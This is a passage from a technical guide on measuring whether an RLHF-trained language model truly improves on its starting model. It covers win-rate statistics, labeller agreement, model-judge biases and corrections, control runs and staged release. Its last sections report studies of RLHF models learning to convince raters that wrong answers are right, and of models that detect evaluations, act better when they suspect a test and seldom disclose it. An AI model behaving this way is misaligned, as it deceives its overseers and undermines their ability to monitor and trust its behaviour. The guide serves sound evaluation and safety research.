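6. The developer applies a decision rule written down before the test, for example to release the model only if the whole interval lies above 50 percent.

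A model that wins 440 of 800 comparisons has a win rate of 55 percent, with an interval from 51.6 to 58.4 percent, so it passes. If there are ties, the formula makes the interval slightly too wide.

To choose n, the developer decides on the smallest improvement worth detecting. For a 5 percent false-positive rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate w (80 percent power), the test needs

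n = [ 1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 √( w(1 − w) ) ]² / (w − 0.5)².

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

A test with too few comparisons is likely to miss a small improvement, and to exaggerate it when it does detect it. With 100 comparisons, a model with a true win rate of 55 percent has only about a 17 percent chance of a significant result. It has to win at least 60 of the comparisons to reach significance, so any significant result in its favour will show a lead at least twice as large as the true one.

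Stopping the test at the first significant difference raises the false-positive rate. If two models are equally good and the developer checks the result at five evenly spaced points, the rate rises from 5 to about 14 percent. The developer should therefore finish all the planned comparisons before checking for significance, or use a stricter threshold at each check.

### Pairing and clustering

A win rate compares two answers to the same prompt, so a hard prompt affects both models. Benchmark scores allow the same kind of pairing, but only if the developer analyses the difference on each question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, gives the standard error of the difference between models A and B as

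SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · ρ ),

where ρ is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. If both models have a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference has a standard error of 2.1 points without pairing and 1.5 with pairing at a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then achieves as much as doubling the number of questions. A policy and its starting model share most of their training, so their scores are likely to be well correlated.

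The number of questions needed to detect a difference δ with 80 percent power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' expected scores, σ² is the average variance of each model's score when it answers the same question repeatedly, and K is the number of answers per question. Miller's example assumes that each model's expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the two models' expected scores have a correlation of 0.5, and that scores don't vary between repeated answers. These assumptions give an ω² of 1/12, so detecting a 3-point difference takes about 730 questions. Miller mistakenly uses 1/9 and gets 969.

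Sampling several answers to each question matters more than this correction. If the models instead give pass-or-fail answers with the same expected scores, the test needs about 3,600 questions with one answer each, or about 1,000 with ten answers each. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce the noise from sampling, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

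Both formulas assume that questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ over groups of [ Σ within the group of (score − mean) ]² ).

DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the clustering of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions were only as informative as about 1,000 independent ones.

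The same applies to win rates when a developer collects several judgements per prompt. If each prompt has m judgements with a correlation of ρ, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgements per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, it rises from 780 to about 2,900. Several prompts from the same user or document also form a group.

### Careful human comparison

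Before relying on their labellers, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a small group of early labellers. They then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labellers completed paid training on a shared set of summaries, and the researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

For each comparison, labellers first read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what they understood. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post might miss. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement. Most batches also included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the human-written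 references. The rate at which labellers preferred the model's summaries stayed roughly constant, whereas a change would have suggested that their standards were drifting.

In comparisons between summaries from one small supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. In the evaluations behind the published win rates, labellers agreed with both researchers and each other 73 percent of the time.

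If every pair has one better answer and labellers make independent errors, 73 percent agreement between two labellers means that each is right about 84 percent of the time. These errors pull the win rate toward 50 percent. A model that is better on 60 percent of prompts would win only about 57 percent of comparisons, and detecting its advantage would take about 420 comparisons instead of 190.

Majority votes reduce the errors. On part of the training data, taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. But under the assumptions above, judging three prompts once each gives more evidence about the win rate than judging one prompt three times.

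The researchers also estimated what the win rate would be if both summaries had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the human choices:

log-odds that people prefer the new answer = a_new − a_old + b · log( new length / old length ),

and then set the length term to zero. If a_new − a_old is 0.4, b is 1 and the new answers are 20 percent longer, the fitted win rate is 64 percent before the correction and 60 percent after it. In the actual study, this correction produced the drop of about 5 points mentioned earlier. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and the supervised model of the same size.

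Length control can also remove real improvements. If a new model's answers are longer because they include a step that the old model's answers left out, the regression may attribute part of the resulting gain to length. A developer should therefore report the win rate with and without length control, and read some of the longer answers.

Reading the answers also helped Stiennon and colleagues explain why labellers, surprisingly, preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. On average, labellers gave the opening sentences 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summaries 5.54. Adjusting for length lowered the first score to 5.68, so length accounted for most of the gap. The researchers then read 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences. The references were a poor standard and the labellers' choices were reasonable, since 13 of the 20 reference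 summaries omitted a key point and ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

### Biases of model judges

A language model used as a judge can make thousands of comparisons for much less than people would cost, but it may favour an answer for reasons unrelated to quality, such as its position. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of its content in 30 percent of cases and judges correctly in the rest. A model that is better on 60 percent of prompts would appear to win 72 percent of comparisons if its answers always came first. Randomising the order removes this advantage, but the model would then appear to win only 57 percent, which understates its lead. The developer can also run every comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties. This reveals the bias but doubles the number of calls to the judge.

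Length bias matters particularly after RLHF, because training against the reward model may have made the policy's answers longer. The same regression can estimate how much answer length affects a model judge's judgments.

Self-preference is a judge's bias toward text written by itself or by related models. The bias partly cancels out if the policy and the starting model write in similar styles. It doesn't cancel out if training has moved the policy toward the judge's style, which is a particular risk when the judge also supplied the reward. A judge from another model family is safer, though it may still share some errors.

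A second kind of test can reveal damage that the first doesn't. In one of the CHERRL runs, Arena-Hard didn't show the damage from self-praise, but Wang and colleagues also tested the policy on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, where it scored 3.9, below the starting model's 4.5.

### Correcting a judged win rate

If the developer knows how often a model judge errs, a formula from medical testing can correct its win rate. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge picks the new model's answer when people prefer that answer, and let q₀ be the probability that it picks the old model's answer when people prefer that one. For a true win rate θ, the judge's expected win rate p is

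p = θ q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge agrees with people 80 percent of the time when they prefer the new model (q₁ = 0.8) and 70 percent of the time when they prefer the starting one (q₀ = 0.7). If the judged win rate is 58 percent, the true rate is (0.58 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 56 percent. A judged win rate of 55 percent is no evidence of improvement, because this judge would give the new model that rate even if people were evenly split. When the true rate is above 60 percent, the judged rate is lower than the true one.

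Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set that people have also judged. They then include the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval:

variance of θ ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of comparisons that only the model judges, m₁ is the number of calibration comparisons in which people preferred the new model, and m₀ is the number in which they preferred the old one.

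A test of the correction used human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10 percent of the votes for calibration. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 95 to 99 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could rarely distinguish a 55 percent win rate from 50 percent.

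The developer could instead spend the human judgements on measuring the win rate directly. These are approximate margins for the example above with 200 human judgements:

| Method | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| People only | ±6.9 |
| Corrected judge, 1,000 judged comparisons | ±13.3 |
| Corrected judge, unlimited judged comparisons | ±11.8 |
| People and judge combined, unlimited judged comparisons | ±5.9 |

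The correction is less precise than the human judgements alone because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is only 0.5 here, and so doubles every error. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge that is equally accurate in both directions must agree with people at least 85 percent of the time for the correction to beat a human-only test when the win rate is near 50 percent. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

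The last row of the table uses a method called PPI++, which starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it:

θ = human win rate + λ · (judge's win rate on all the other prompts − judge's win rate on the human-judged prompts).

If λ is 0.5 and people prefer the new model in 57 percent of the 200 comparisons, while the judge prefers it in 60 percent of those and 58 percent of the rest, the estimate is 56 percent. The estimate is below 57 percent because the judge's verdicts suggest that the prompts people saw slightly favoured the new model. The prompts shown to people must be a random sample of the test prompts. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind become biased when the true win rate differs between the two sets, while their own correction remains valid as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same.

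That condition is a serious problem after RLHF, because training the model can change how often the judge errs on its answers. For example, a judge might mark single answers as right or wrong for two models that are each right half the time. It accepts 80 percent of right answers from both, but it accepts 30 percent of the starting model's wrong answers and 50 percent of the new model's. The raw scores are then 55 and 65 percent. A developer who calibrates the judge on the starting model and corrects both scores gets 50 and 70 percent. The correction doubles the apparent improvement from 10 to 20 points, even though the two models are equally accurate.

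Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions and found that using one calibration for both models produced a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. With Mistral Large as the judge, q₀ + q₁ − 1, which would be 0 for a judge that guesses, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's.

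Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model, along with the difference between them and confidence intervals for both. Even if the interval for the difference includes zero, sharing a calibration may still be unsafe, since a small calibration set can produce a wide interval. When a policy has been trained against a reward model, collecting new human judgements on the final model's answers is safer, because a calibration set from an earlier checkpoint may miss errors the policy has since learned to exploit.

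### When people are misled

These corrections treat human judgement as the truth, but RLHF can also make wrong answers more convincing to people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had a few minutes to check each answer, either to a question about a long passage or to a programming problem. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

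If half of a model's answers are wrong and raters accept wrong answers 24 percentage points more often, the model's apparent accuracy rises by 12 points. More raters would only measure the same mistaken preference more precisely, and a confidence interval wouldn't account for this bias because it covers only sampling error.

The time limit probably made the raters easier to mislead, so the effect may be smaller for experts with more time. But ordinary labellers often work quickly too. A developer can include some tasks with known answers, such as programming tasks with complete tests, and measure how often raters accept wrong answers from each model. If the rate is higher for the new model, its win rate on similar tasks without an answer key is less trustworthy. For those tasks, the developer can pay experts to check a smaller sample thoroughly.

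### Whether the reward caused the improvement

A blind comparison can show that the final model is better than the starting one without showing why. That may be enough to decide whether to release the model, but a developer who plans to reuse the reward model or stopping rule also needs to know whether it caused the improvement.

One control is to repeat the training run with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, and the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so only about 8 points of that gain depended on the rewards being correct. The researchers argue that training strengthened useful habits the model already had, such as working through problems in code. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

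In a reply, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this effect to contamination, meaning that the Qwen models had probably seen benchmark problems during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model but random ones did not. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who compared the trained model only with the starting model would have credited the reward with too much of the gain.

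For a preference reward model, the developer can create a control run by shuffling the scores among the answers to each prompt. This keeps the scale of the rewards but breaks their connection to quality. The control run should be as long as the real run and use the same procedure for choosing a checkpoint, so that any gain from these choices appears in both runs.

Another control gives the starting model the same resources as the trained policy. If the trained policy writes answers twice as long, the developer could let the starting model write two answers and have the reward model pick one. To judge the training method, the developer could use the same amount of computation for more supervised fine-tuning. If a simpler use of the same computation works as well, an improvement over the starting model is a weak argument for RLHF.

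Results also vary with the random seed. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that changing only the seed used to generate answers could shift scores on small mathematics benchmarks by several points. AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. When the team evaluated published reinforcement learning methods under the same conditions, many of the reported gains shrank or disappeared.

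Generating more answers reduces that noise, but it can't show how much results vary between training runs. For example, three runs of the same recipe might improve accuracy by 4, 1 and −1 points. The average gain is 1.3 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −5 to 8. Testing the first model on thousands of questions could establish that it is better than its starting model, and the developer could reasonably release it, but this wouldn't show that a fourth run would improve accuracy.

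### Staged release

Test prompts may differ from what users ask, so a developer can release the new model to a small share of users, chosen at random to make the comparison fair, and expand in stages. The developer should assign each user to one model, since a person who switches between models during a conversation can't judge either properly. Messages from the same user then form a group, so the analysis needs standard errors clustered by user.

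Live use can also reveal failures that are too rare to show up in a test of several hundred prompts. If a serious failure never occurs in n independent conversations, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure. This assumes the developer would have noticed a failure if one had occurred. The size of each stage should depend on which failures the developer wants to detect before more users receive the model.

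Each release stage needs a condition for returning to the old model, which has to stay available. User ratings alone are a poor condition, as the GPT-4o A/B tests showed. Independent reviewers can compare a random sample of conversations if users consent and private details are removed. Some harms, such as growing emotional reliance, may appear only after a short release stage has ended.

### Models that suspect a test

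Pre-release tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. A model that recognizes an evaluation may also behave differently during it.

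A new model can look safer than its starting model simply because it more often suspects that it is being tested. Suppose both models behave badly in 1 percent of cases when they suspect a test and 5 percent when they don't. If the starting model suspects a test 20 percent of the time, its measured rate is 4.2 percent. If the new model suspects one 90 percent of the time, its measured rate is 1.4 percent. In ordinary use, where neither suspects a test, both would behave badly 5 percent of the time. A larger test or a better judge would not remove the difference in measured rates.

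Experiments at Apollo Research give some reason to expect such a difference. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing models' awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. The size of the effect may vary between models, so the developer has to measure it for each one.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested underestimates how often it recognizes a test. In an earlier AISI test of Claude Opus 4.6, described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Anthropic has therefore also looked for internal signs of awareness. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the result for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2.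 In 43 percent of audit transcripts, a judge found internal signs that awareness had influenced a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

A developer can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects the results by running the same tests with that awareness suppressed, for instance by altering the activations associated with it. This may change other behaviour too, so the starting model needs the same intervention. The developer can also test with prompts from real conversations, which contain fewer clues that they are part of a test, and compare the results with behaviour during the staged release. Awareness probably affects a win rate on everyday tasks less than a test of honesty or safety, because ordinary requests, such as summarizing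 a post, look less like alignment tests.
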